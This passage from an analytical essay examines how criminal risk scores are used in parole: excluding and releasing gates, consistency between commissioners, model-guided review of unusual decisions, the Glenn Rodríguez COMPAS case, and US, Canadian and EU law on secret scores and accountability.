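The warden's exception would fit Louisiana's existing procedures. State law already makes the warden a non-voting member of the parole committee, and a warden spoke up for Allen. Suppose wardens could refer barred prisoners to the board, and referred 150 of the 600 in the example. If the board released 100 of them and 20 reoffended, the exception would restore 80 of the 135 successful paroles that the bar would prevent, along with 20 of the 45 failures, a ratio of four to one. How often wardens would use the power is less certain, because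 a warden who signs a petition takes on blame that he could avoid by doing nothing, just as a commissioner does when he departs from a recommendation.

### Gates that release

A cut-off score can also work in the prisoner's favour, if everyone below it is released without a hearing. Michigan's rule for prisoners with high guideline scores comes close, but the parole board still decides each case and can refuse parole for a listed reason. Louisiana had a form of release without a hearing, called administrative parole, until the legislature repealed it in 2019. The provisions left in the 2020 code do not tie it to a risk score. As a safeguard, they gave the prosecutor or the victim 30 days to object and ask for a hearing if the original charge was for a violent or sexual crime.

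In the invented group of 100 prisoners, 30 were at the low risk level, and 6 of those were arrested after release. Suppose that commissioners would have released 20 of the 30, including 3 of the 6 who were arrested. Automatic release would add the other 10, whom the board would have kept in prison. Of those 10, 7 were not arrested and 3 were.

| | Gate that excludes | Gate that releases |
|---|---|---|
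| Mistakes it prevents | Releases by commissioners that would have failed | Refusals by commissioners that were not needed |
| Mistakes it adds | Holds people whom commissioners would have released safely | Releases people whom commissioners would have held and who reoffend |
| How the added mistakes show up | Usually not at all | As new arrests |

Lawmakers may abolish a rule that releases people with low scores after one of them commits a notorious crime, even if the rule did better than the parole board. A rule that bars people from parole consideration because of their scores can be far too strict for years without any event that forces lawmakers to reconsider it, because nobody can prove what an excluded person would have done if released. Alexander, for example, might have lived quietly with his daughter in New Orleans.

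As with a model's vote, designers could learn from new arrests that a releasing gate was too generous, but they would have no similar record to show that an excluding gate was too strict. Officials could correct for this by giving a small random share of the excluded prisoners a hearing. The commissioners could still refuse them parole, and the state would learn how many they released and how those people fared.

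## Consistency between commissioners and the review of unusual decisions

A board is consistent if it decides similar cases the same way, whichever commissioners hear them. Under an excluding gate, everyone above the cut-off gets the same decision, because no commissioner hears their cases. Under the other designs, the decision can depend on who sits on the panel.

A board can be consistent and still be wrong. If it denied parole to everyone, and 60 of 100 prisoners would have stayed out of trouble, it would be wrong about all 60. Inconsistency guarantees some error if each case has a right answer, because when two commissioners would rule differently on the same case, one of them must be wrong. If two commissioners picked at random would disagree on 30 percent of cases, then on average commissioners are wrong in at least 15 percent. Ending the disagreement removes that minimum, but errors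 may still increase if the commissioner who was right gives way.

It can also be hard to tell which cases are alike. Laqueur and Venancio quote the California rule that lets a panel consider "all relevant, reliable information available". In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) count fifteen factors in the state's regulations, including whether the offence showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". Two commissioners could lawfully disagree about whether the same robbery fits that description.

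### How far California's commissioners differ

Several earlier teams read California's transcripts by hand. Their studies, which Bell and colleagues list, cover roughly 100 to 750 hearings each, leaving few cases per commissioner. Laqueur and Venancio processed their much larger set by computer. For a Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Project Recon*, Hong (2023) used software to analyse 35,105 transcripts of hearings held between 2007 and 2019 for people serving life sentences. Annotators read 688 of the transcripts and recorded 55 facts about each. For the whole collection, the software then extracted 18 of these facts, such as the date of the last disciplinary write-up and whether the prisoner had a job offer.

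For each hearing, Hong calculated how often the presiding commissioner had granted parole in the past. Commissioners at the 10th percentile had granted it in 4.8 percent of cases and those at the 90th percentile in 34.4 percent, or 7.2 times as often. Part of this gap arises because the board granted parole more often over the period and some prisons hold people with worse records. Hong estimates that the gap shrinks to 2.8 times after allowing for the year, the type of prison, the offence, the psychologist's risk rating and other facts.

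The adjusted figure of 2.8 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. A prisoner with a 10 percent chance of parole before the stricter commissioner would have about a 24 percent chance before the more lenient one, and a prisoner with a 40 percent chance would have about a 65 percent chance. The raw odds ratio is about 10.5, so the controls account for much of the gap.

The remaining difference between commissioners is still large compared with what a prisoner can do to improve his own odds. Each year without a disciplinary offence raised the odds of parole by only about 2 percent. At that rate, a prisoner would need roughly 50 years of good conduct to make up for having the stricter commissioner. This comparison is rough, because in the 688 hearings that annotators read, each year without an offence raised the odds by 6 percent, although the commissioner's record also mattered more there.

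A regression can give misleading results if commissioners' caseloads differ in ways that the data omit. Hong therefore also compared commissioners who sat at the same prison in the same year, assuming that chance decided who heard which case. Suppose that two commissioners each hear 50 cases at a prison and together grant parole in 20. A computer shuffles the 100 cases between them thousands of times, and nearly every shuffle gives each commissioner between 4 and 16 of the grants. If one of them granted parole only twice, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

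Hong ran 10,000 such shuffles for the 52 commissioners who had heard at least 50 cases. Fourteen of them fell outside the expected range, though each had about a one in a thousand chance of doing so by luck.

The other 38 were not necessarily consistent. A commissioner with few hearings has a wide expected range and can be quite unusual without falling outside it. The test also compares only grant rates. If two commissioners would each release 20 of the same 100 prisoners but choose entirely different people, they would disagree on 40 cases, and the test would not detect the disagreement. The result could also overstate the differences if hearings were not assigned randomly, for example because lawyers postponed them to avoid a strict commissioner. In California, a deputy sits beside the commissioner, and Hong did not measure the deputies' influence separately.

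These differences arose even though commissioners shared a source of advice, the risk rating from the board's psychologists. The rating predicted the outcome better than any other fact of the case. The odds of parole for a prisoner rated low risk were 4.4 times those of an otherwise similar prisoner rated moderate and 19.4 times those of one rated high. Part of this association must reflect facts that both the psychologist and the commissioner knew. The data include no comparable hearings without a rating, so they cannot show whether the ratings made commissioners' decisions more consistent.

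### When a shared score narrows disagreement

The effect of an advisory score on consistency depends on the weight that each commissioner gives it. Suppose that a commissioner starts with his own estimate of a prisoner's risk and moves part of the way towards the model's. If w is the weight he gives the model, then

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × model's estimate

If two commissioners give the model the same weight w, it contributes the same amount to both estimates, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − w. For example, if one commissioner estimates the risk at 20 percent, the other at 50 percent and the model at 30 percent, a weight of 0.6 gives final estimates of 26 and 38 percent. The gap falls from 30 points to 12. If both commissioners release people whose estimated risk is below 40 percent, they would now both release this person.

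Commissioners who agree on a prisoner's risk can end up disagreeing if they give the model's estimate different weights. Suppose both commissioners estimate a risk of 30 percent and the model's estimate is 60 percent. One ignores the model and stays at 30 percent. The other gives it a weight of 0.8 and moves to 54 percent. They are now on opposite sides of the 40 percent cut-off, so the prisoner's release depends on who hears the case. The gap between them is the difference in their weights multiplied by the distance between the model's estimate and their original one, which here is 0.8 × 30 = 24 percentage points. With the same weights, the gap grows as the model's estimate gets further from theirs.

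Commissioners who give the model's estimate the same weight can end up disagreeing because of it when their own estimates are near the cut-off. If two commissioners estimate 30 and 38 percent and the model estimates 60 percent, giving the model a weight of 0.2 raises their estimates to 36 and 42.4 percent. The estimates are now closer together, but only the first commissioner would release the prisoner, whereas both would have done so before.

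There is little field evidence on whether decision-makers differ in how much weight they give scores. Former Louisiana commissioners recall that some colleagues treated a moderate or high rating as decisive and others did not, which resembles the example with weights of 0 and 0.8. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only some bail judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations, so the judges evidently used those recommendations differently. Hong estimated a single average effect of the psychologist's rating, which cannot show whether some California commissioners relied on it more than others. A board could check its own records to see whether grant rates fall more steeply with the score for some commissioners than for others.

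Advice about risk also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two commissioners who both put a prisoner's risk at 30 percent will still disagree about parole if one tolerates a risk of 20 percent and the other 40. A follow-or-explain rule, which requires commissioners to follow a recommendation or give written reasons for departing from it, can narrow this disagreement. Suppose that the guidelines recommend release below 35 percent and denial above it, and that both commissioners dislike departing from a recommendation as much as they dislike 10 extra percentage points of risk. The stricter one will now release people up to 30 percent, and the more lenient one will deny parole to anyone above 35. They will disagree only about people between 30 and 35 percent, instead of everyone between 20 and 40. But if the stricter commissioner did not mind writing reasons, they would still disagree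 about everyone between 20 and 35.

Counting the prediction as a vote can widen the differences between panels. Suppose two strict commissioners would each grant parole to 20 percent of prisoners of a certain type, two lenient ones would each grant it to 60 percent, and all four vote independently. If a tie means denial, the strict pair releases 4 percent of these prisoners and the lenient pair 36 percent. If the model breaks ties in favour of release, the figures become 36 and 84 percent. The gap grows from 32 to 48 points because the lenient pair splits more often, so the model's vote releases more of its prisoners.

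When a risk score is used as a gate to decide who gets a hearing, commissioners cannot reach different decisions about the prisoners it excludes, but they can still differ over those who get a hearing. The gate also makes the score the only test of whether two cases are alike, so a bedridden prisoner is treated the same as any other prisoner with that score.

### Choosing which decisions to look at again

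Predictions can also help make rulings more consistent without influencing the original decision. Laqueur and Copus would let judges or commissioners decide as they do now, and then use a model to choose which new rulings to review. The model would be trained on past rulings without regard to who made them. The program codes a grant as 1 and a denial as 0, and measures how far each ruling is from the predicted chance of a grant. Reviewers start with the rulings that differ most from the prediction.

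| Case | Predicted chance of parole | Ruling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Denied | 0.95 |
| B | 10% | Granted | 0.90 |
| C | 50% | Denied | 0.50 |
| D | 95% | Granted | 0.05 |

Laqueur and Copus illustrate the gap of 0.95 with an asylum claim, but the calculation is the same for parole. If the model's prediction is correct and 95 percent of commissioners would have released the prisoner in case A, something unusual led to the denial, perhaps a harsh commissioner, a bad mood or a string of grants just before.

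They call the gap a decision's "degree of error" and define an error as a decision that most judges would consider wrong. They defend this definition by arguing that appeals already exist to enforce the consensus view. The definition suits a tool for consistency, but it assumes that most of the board is never wrong.

Choosing the right files matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose that 100 of a board's 1,000 denials are wrong, and that reviewers have time to read 100 files. Suppose also that they reverse 80 percent of the wrong denials they read and 10 percent of the right ones. A random 100 files would contain about 10 wrong denials, so the reviewers would correct 8 and make 9 new mistakes, a net increase of one. If the 100 most unusual denials contained 40 wrong ones, the reviewers would correct 32 and make 6 new mistakes. Laqueur and Copus point out that if reviewers read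 only wrong denials, even deciding by coin toss would reduce the number of errors.

Such a list would fit easily into California's current review system. Bell and colleagues report that the governor's office reviews every grant of parole but, because its resources are limited, only a small fraction of denials. A denial does not become final for 120 days, which leaves time for a program to process the transcript and a reviewer to read it.

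The ranking does little about the cases in which the outcome depends most on which commissioner decides. Two commissioners picked at random would disagree less than 10 percent of the time when the predicted chance of parole is 95 percent, but half the time when it is 50 percent. Any ruling in a 50 percent case has a gap of only 0.5, so reviewers with a full list may never reach case C. Laqueur and Copus suggest that a court might review these contested cases to develop the law. A parole board could similarly use them to find out where its commissioners need a clearer rule.

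### Does review avoid the usual objections?

Laqueur and Copus argue that their proposal largely avoids three common complaints about algorithms in law. The first is a due process complaint that a statistical score gives a person no individual reason for the result. They reply that courts already screen appeals by fees or a quick preliminary reading, neither of which examines each case fully, and that under their proposal a human still decides every case on its merits.

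This reply is persuasive if the list adds reviews to those that prisoners can already get. It is weaker if a board uses the list to ration reviews, since a prisoner whose denial looks ordinary could then lose his chance of one. Laqueur and Copus mention the option of charging higher fees for appeals against decisions with small gaps, which would be hard on people who earn almost nothing in prison. The list can also include decisions to grant parole. In case B, the algorithm's flag starts a process that could keep a prisoner locked up after he has just won parole. A board could avoid this by listing only denials.

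They answer the worry about gaming by arguing that a prisoner who manipulated the model would gain only a review, which a weak case would probably fail. The board could therefore publish the model. But commissioners may have more to gain from gaming it than prisoners do. Bell and colleagues describe a prisoner whose account of his offence did not change between two hearings. The commissioner who denied him parole stated that the prisoner contested part of the offence, while a different commissioner, who later granted it, stated that he did not. If a model uses such statements as facts, a commissioner can make a denial look ordinary by how he describes the case, even unintentionally.

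The third complaint is lock-in. Laqueur and Copus expect a review tool to avoid it because designers can retrain the tool on new human rulings. Retraining helps only if commissioners rule as they would without the tool. A commissioner who doesn't want colleagues to re-examine his decisions can avoid review by ruling as the model predicts. If many did this, the new rulings would partly repeat the old ones, and the board would look more consistent while learning less from each commissioner's judgment. This effect is likely to be weaker than it would be if the model had a vote, since commissioners can still decide as they like.

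### What a flag can and cannot tell a reviewer

An unusual decision may be right because the commissioner had information that was missing from the model's data. In 119 of the 688 hearings that Hong's annotators read, the board said it had considered confidential information and did not say it had set that information aside. A denial based on a credible confidential report of a threat would look inexplicable when compared with the predictions of a model trained on transcripts.

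The model may also rely on incorrect facts. When Hong tested software that extracted prisoners' level of education, it matched the annotators' answer in 89 of 106 transcripts. Several of the errors involved prisoners who had taken college courses but whose transcripts mentioned a high school certificate more often. Adding the facts from the transcripts still improved Hong's model of parole outcomes, raising its AUC from 0.73 with structured data alone to 0.82. That model also used the presiding commissioner's past grant rate as a predictor, which a review tool would have to leave out.

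Errors that the whole board shares are harder to deal with because they are not flagged. If 95 percent of commissioners would wrongly deny parole to a certain type of prisoner, each denial has a gap of 0.05 and goes to the bottom of the list, while a correct grant of parole has a gap of 0.95. In New York, such a list would miss many low-risk men whom the board routinely refused. A board could look for them by using an outcome model to rank denials separately, starting with the lowest predicted risk, although selective labels would make that ranking less reliable.

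Bell and colleagues explain how the same problem can entrench racial bias. Suppose that commissioners grant parole to 70 percent of white prisoners and 40 percent of Black prisoners with otherwise similar records. A denial then has a gap of 0.7 for a white prisoner and 0.4 for a Black prisoner, so reviewers examine the white prisoner's case first. Leaving race out of the model may not help if other facts in it correlate with race. If designers retrain the tool on the denials that reviewers reversed, it will learn to flag more cases like the white prisoner's.

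Reviewers may also defer to the flag. Someone who reads that 95 percent of commissioners would have granted parole may reverse the denial without studying the file, and the reversal will then seem to confirm the flag. Bell and colleagues propose periodically comparing flagged cases with randomly chosen ones, and adjusting the tool if reviewers reverse more of the random cases. To detect deference as well, the board would have to hide which cases are flagged. For example, reviewers might reverse 30 of 100 flagged denials when they can see the flag, 18 of 100 when they cannot, and 10 of 100 random denials. The tool would then be finding more doubtful denials than random selection does, but 12 of the 30 reversals would be due to reviewers seeing the flag.

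### The Recon Approach

Bell and colleagues use computers to study commissioners' decisions rather than to predict what prisoners will do. Their Recon Approach is meant to find the factors that influence decisions across a whole system (reconnaissance) and to identify individual rulings for a second look (reconsideration). Hong's results on commissioners' grant rates are an example of reconnaissance. Commissioners see no prediction before they rule. The intended users include legislators, oversight bodies, journalists and lawyers.

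The approach follows earlier research on the death penalty. David Baldus and his colleagues collected information by hand from thousands of case records and found that a death sentence was more likely if the victim was white than if the victim was Black. Lawyers relied on this work in decades of litigation, and some states changed their laws. The research also helped courts compare a death sentence with the punishments in similar cases, which is a form of reconsideration.

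Bell and colleagues built a preliminary display from 426 California parole hearings of people who had committed their crimes when young. A user enters the facts of an imaginary case, such as the offence and the years served, and the program shows the most similar real cases and their outcomes. A review tool could work in the same way. In their hypothetical example, 90 percent of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed over 15 programmes and had no write-ups for five years receive parole, and the tool would flag the 10 percent who are denied. A reviewer could question this comparison more easily than a bare probability, because they could read the neighbouring cases and judge whether they were really similar.

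Reconsideration alone would repeat the racial bias described above, so Bell and colleagues insist on combining it with reconnaissance. If reconnaissance showed that Black prisoners fared worse than similar white ones, designers could have the tool flag the denial of any Black prisoner for whom the model would have predicted parole if he were not Black. In the earlier example, the prisoner's gap would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. A state that forbids its board to consider race might not permit this, but it could still use the reconnaissance findings to change its procedures.

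Someone must decide which facts the software extracts, and it cannot detect inconsistency in anything left out. Even when designers include a rare fact, it has little influence on the model if it matters greatly in only 20 hearings out of 35,000. Bell and colleagues would therefore consult commissioners, prisoners, lawyers and others on the choice of facts, repeat this periodically, and publish rejected suggestions with the reasons for rejecting them. They would also search for unusual language. An early version of their software found a hearing in which a commissioner called the prisoner a "smart ass", which a ranking based only on outcomes could have missed.

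Hong considers the objection that officials might use the extracted facts to decide cases by formula, and answers that in California many of those facts become available only when commissioners discuss them at the hearing. Better prison records could remove this practical obstacle. Hong also thinks the tool is unlikely to lead officials to cancel more grants, since they already review all of them.

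Laqueur and Copus report no trial of their ranking. Bell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the technology for flagging individual cases was not yet fully developed, and Hong still described reconsideration as future work in a 2023 dissertation. The researchers needed public records requests and a lawsuit to obtain their data, so outsiders who want to build such a tool cannot count on a board's help.

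## Reasons, appeals and responsibility for errors

A board can review its unusual decisions without any prisoner asking it to. But a prisoner who thinks his risk score is wrong has to find someone with the power to correct it, and then someone willing to decide his case again. Glenn Rodríguez faced this problem in New York, where the score was only advisory.

### One wrong answer

Rodríguez went to prison in 1990, at the age of 16, according to his later employer, the Center for Community Alternatives. The parole board refused to release him in 2016. In a New York Times opinion article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler writes that the board did so because of his high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodríguez found that one of the answers behind the score was wrong. The company that sells COMPAS treats the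 weight of each answer as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had affected his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score, argued for release despite it, and left prison in mid-May.

Wexler was arguing for disclosure, and her article neither identifies the wrong answer nor quotes the board's decision. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, write more generally that people with wrong COMPAS scores have had no way to correct them after a decision, but cite Wexler's work for this. The board later released the prisoner with the same score, which also complicates her explanation because it shows that the score alone did not rule out parole. The first panel may have given the score more weight or had other reasons for denying parole.

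If the weights are secret, a prisoner can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it changed his risk level. Suppose a man scores 8 on the invented ten-point scale, where high risk starts at 7. If the wrong answer added 1 point, his correct score is 7 and he is still high risk. If it added 2, his correct score is 6 and he is moderate risk. Without the weights, neither he nor a commissioner can tell how many points the wrong answer added.

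Many wrong answers may have no effect on the risk score. *Official Response to Science Advances*, by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says that the risk assessment has six inputs, not the 137 counted by a study it disputes, and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs. That response was about Florida data, and New York uses a different version. If New York's version also has few inputs, an error in one of them could change the score substantially.

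Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 75 percent of people with 137 answers will have at least one mistake, compared with 6 percent of people with six answers. Only about 40 percent of people with 137 answers would have two or more mistakes, so *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the journal version of the paper by Rudin, Wang and Coker, is too pessimistic in claiming that a 1 percent error rate could put several mistakes on almost everyone's questionnaire.

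Mistakes can also make a prisoner look safer than he is. The same paper describes a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's long criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander.

### How little the Constitution requires

The U.S. Constitution forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process of law, but this gives most parole applicants very little protection. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that prisoners have no constitutional right to release before a valid sentence ends. A state can still create a protected expectation of release through the wording of its parole law. The Court accepted that Nebraska had done so, because its statute required the parole board to release an eligible prisoner unless the board found one of four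 listed reasons to defer release.

Even a prisoner with a protected expectation of parole is entitled only to a chance to be heard and, if the board denies parole, an explanation of where he fell short. The board does not have to specify the evidence it relied on. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that a prisoner's file might contain false information, but it did not rule on access to files because the prisoners had not raised the issue.

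*Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) applied the same standard to two California prisoners. A federal appeals court had ruled for them because it thought the evidence did not support the decisions to keep them in prison. The Supreme Court reversed. Both men had spoken at their hearings, had access to their records beforehand and been told the reasons for the decisions, and the Court held that the federal inquiry should have ended there. California's rule that a denial needs "some evidence" of danger was a matter for the state courts.

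New York prisoners have even less protection. In *Barna v. Travis* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the state's parole law creates no protected expectation of release. Rodríguez therefore had no clear federal right to an accurate score. He would have had little more protection in California, where a hearing and a stated reason would have satisfied the federal courts, even if that reason was an incorrect score.

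Under these cases, a rule requiring release for everyone with a low score would resemble Nebraska's statute, so a prisoner placed above the cut-off by a clerical error could claim a constitutional right to contest the error. Louisiana's score requirement does not guarantee release to anyone, so the people it excludes lack that claim. Michigan's law, which limits denials to a closed list of reasons, is more like Nebraska's. A federal appeals court rejected a claim under Michigan's older guidelines in *Crump v. Lafler* (2011), but the 2018 amendment has since reduced the board's discretion to deny parole.

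### Appealing in New York

State law offered Rodríguez more recourse. The Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual's *Chapter 32 Parole* (2025) and the Parole Preparation Project's *Appealing Denials of Parole Release in New York State* (2022) explain that a prisoner first appeals to the board's own appeals unit and can then ask a court to review the decision under Article 78 of the state's civil practice law. State regulations allow an administrative appeal if the record shows that commissioners relied on erroneous information, a ground that fits his complaint.

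Courts usually defer to the board. *Matter of Lewis v. Stanford* (2017) states that they will not disturb a denial if the board followed the statute. The board must consider COMPAS, but it can give other factors more weight. In *Bush v. Annucci* (2017), the prisoner's scores were mixed, and the court let the board emphasize the brutality of his crimes more. Rodríguez would have found it hard to show that a wrong score mattered if the board could justify the same result on another ground.

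Some prisoners successfully challenge parole denials. According to the New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), a man serving 25 years to life argued that the panel had not considered his COMPAS assessment or had departed from it. The appeals unit reversed the denial about ten months after the panel made it. Records from the New York State Board of Parole (2025) with the same prisoner number show another denial in November 2023 and another reversal 14 months later. The Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021), a trial court despite its name, granted a different prisoner's petition that raised COMPAS and the quality of the board's reasons.

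A prisoner who wins an appeal usually gets a new hearing rather than release. Prison Legal News' *New York Parole Board Repeatedly Held in Contempt* describes a 2015 ruling that held the board in contempt for failing to rehear a case properly. A higher court reversed that ruling in 2016 because a different panel had reheard the case and considered the prisoner's COMPAS assessment. A New York denial lasts at most 24 months, so an appeal that takes 10 to 14 months brings the next hearing forward by about a year. Rodríguez had another hearing in 2017, perhaps sooner than he would have had one through an appeal. A new panel would also have seen the same score unless someone had corrected the answer.

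### A secret score that the judge could disregard

The leading American case on secret risk scores concerns sentencing. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Loomis's arguments that he could not test a secret formula, that the score described people like him rather than him individually, and that it improperly included his sex as a factor.

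In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers behind his score, since they came from him or from public records. It accepted the use of group data because the judge had other information and could disregard the score. It also said that taking account of sex made the predictions more accurate. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Indiana's highest court had already approved risk scores as a supplement to other sentencing evidence in *Malenchik v. State* (2010).

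However, the Wisconsin court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence independent of the score. Reports that contain a score must carry warnings, for example that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The court added that letting a score determine the sentence would raise due process problems.

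Rodríguez's experience is a good reason to doubt the court's answer about secrecy. He checked his answers, as the court expected Loomis to do, and found a mistake, but he did not get a new score. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same criticism of *Loomis*, which did not address how much each answer counted.

A judge's freedom to disregard a risk score is also of limited use if she does not know how the score was calculated. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take up the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's point that a judge understands a secret score no better than the defence does. Suppose a prisoner has completed drug treatment. A parole commissioner who does not know how much the prisoner's past drug use raised the score cannot judge how far the treatment should lower it.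 She may ignore the score, or she may largely accept it, which makes it decisive in effect.

*Loomis* does not settle what a parole board may do. Defendants have a due process right to accurate information at sentencing, while New York's parole applicants have no protected expectation of release. A court could forbid judges to let a secret score determine a sentence and still allow a parole board to let one determine a parole date.

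In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* and in her newspaper article, Wexler argues that courts should treat the formula like other commercial secrets in litigation, with no special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases. A court could order the company to show the formula to the defence and forbid the defence to pass it on. The company argues that secrecy protects its investment. Rudin and colleagues answer that simple public models predict reoffending about as well, so the justice system doesn't need the company's product.

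Rodríguez needed only his score recalculated with the right answer, not the formula. The company says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, New York's staff could have recalculated the score and given it to him without revealing any weights. The secrecy continued after his release, and Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reports that a law professor criticized the board for using a tool without disclosing how it works.

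### The same mistake under four designs

In New York the score was advisory, so Rodríguez could tell the commissioners about the mistake, and they could disregard the score without recalculating it. They could also ignore him. They had to give reasons for denying parole, but they did not have to rule on whether the disputed answer was wrong.

New York's duty to explain departures from the scores took effect four months after he left prison, and it would not have helped him. The duty applies only when the board denies parole to someone whose scores favor release, and his score was high. It would have protected him only after someone had corrected the answer and his score had fallen. A rule that also covers grants, like Michigan's, would have made his release harder, because the 2017 panel would have had to justify releasing him despite his score.

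If the score had counted as a third vote alongside two commissioners, Rodríguez would have gone free in 2017 with both commissioners' support. If they had split, the wrong answer used to calculate his score could have kept him in prison. The commissioner who voted against him could have written down her reasons, but they would not have explained why her view prevailed over her colleague's. It would have prevailed because of the score, and neither commissioner knew how the company weighted the answers.

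Under a gate like Louisiana's, he would have had no hearing in either year, whatever his record of rehabilitation. But it would have been easier to prove that the mistake decided the outcome. A board that treats the score as advice can say that it would have refused him anyway, but under a gate the score alone would have denied him a hearing. Staff could enter the correct answer and check whether the new score was below the cut-off. A state with a gate therefore has little excuse for refusing to recalculate.

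| Design | Who gives reasons | What a corrected answer could change | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Commissioners, for the whole decision | How the commissioners see his risk | Commissioners |
| Follow-or-explain rule | Commissioners, with further reasons if they depart | Which decision they have to justify | Commissioners, and whoever set the cut-off |
| Vote | Commissioners, for their own votes | The result, if they split | The commissioners on the winning side, and whoever gave the score a vote |
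| Gate | Officials, who may need only to state the risk level | Whether he gets a hearing | Lawmakers, and the officials who approve and run the tool |

### Canada's duty to check

Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the Correctional Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible, even if no one has complained. A prisoner can ask for a correction, and if the Service refuses, it must attach a note of the request to the information. Under this law, the answer Rodríguez disputed would at least have had a note of his objection attached.

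In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada extended the duty to cover assessment tools as well as facts. The Service had used five psychological and actuarial tools to assess Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence. It had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but it had not done the research to find out. A majority of the court held that this failure breached the Act. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. He won a declaration that the Service had broken the law, but this did not entitle him to release.

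This kind of duty deals with a problem that a prisoner can't solve by checking his answers, because they may all be right while the tool works badly for people like him. Jose Rodriguez, whose case is unrelated to the New York one, was serving a life sentence in Massachusetts for a crime he committed as a juvenile when he challenged a parole denial based partly on a tool called the LS/CMI. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) supported him. According to EPIC (2022), the brief called the tool opaque and unsuitable for young offenders, and a judge questioned the board's lawyer about the brief's arguments. Glenn Rodríguez, whom New York imprisoned at 16, could have asked whether anyone had tested COMPAS on people like him, but in Canada the prison service would have had to find out.

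### When a score counts as the decision

European Union law distinguishes between decisions by people and decisions by machines, so it matters who really decides. The Law Enforcement Directive covers personal data that authorities use to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Its Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A gate without exceptions would probably fail this test, but one that let an official reconsider the case might pass.

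Advisory predictions appear to fall outside the ban because a commissioner makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on this reasoning in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts for lenders, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to give the customer an explanation, because SCHUFA only calculates the score and the lender cannot explain the calculation.

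Rodríguez was in a similar position, because the company, not the board that decided his case, knew the weights. But *SCHUFA* is a ruling on the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover the execution of criminal sentences. The Directive's wording is similar, so a court could apply the same reasoning to parole but would not have to.

It would also need a way to tell when a board draws strongly on a score. In *SCHUFA*, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Such evidence can mislead in parole, because commissioners may reach the decision the score supports without relying on it. Comparing their decisions with those made by commissioners who did not see the score, as was done in Pennsylvania, would be more informative. If commissioners often override the score, it is hard to argue that they draw strongly on it.

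A later judgment comes closer to what Rodríguez needed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a woman refused a phone contract was entitled to a clear explanation of how a credit-scoring company had used her data. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. This right also comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Directive's rules on access do not include an equivalent duty to explain the logic of a score.

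The EU's AI Act will add requirements for the tools themselves. Point 6(d) of Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending and the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it can cover prison services and parole boards. Where a court decides on release, a tool that helps it apply the law may also fall under point 8(a), on the administration of justice. Point scales with rules written entirely by people may not count as AI, so some older instruments could fall outside the Act.

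Article 14 requires designers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An advisory score can meet these requirements if commissioners know how it works. A score that counts as a vote or acts as a gate seems unlikely to meet them unless someone has the power to set it aside. Article 86 gives people affected by such decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

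These duties were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Who takes the blame

American law rarely holds anyone liable for a wrong parole decision. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by the family of a girl whom a parolee had murdered five months after his release. It upheld California's immunity for its officials and found the murder too remote from their decision for federal liability. In *Montero v. Travis* (1999), a federal appeals court held that New York's parole commissioners could not be sued for damages over denials either. A bail case suggests that the designers of risk tools may also be protected. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used in bail decisions, was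 not a "product" under New Jersey's product liability law, so a murdered man's mother could not use that law to sue the foundation that developed the tool.

Commissioners answer mainly to governors, newspapers and their own consciences. People who favour advisory scores argue that a named person remains responsible and cannot claim that a rule forced the decision. Critics reply that this person can still use the score to deflect blame.

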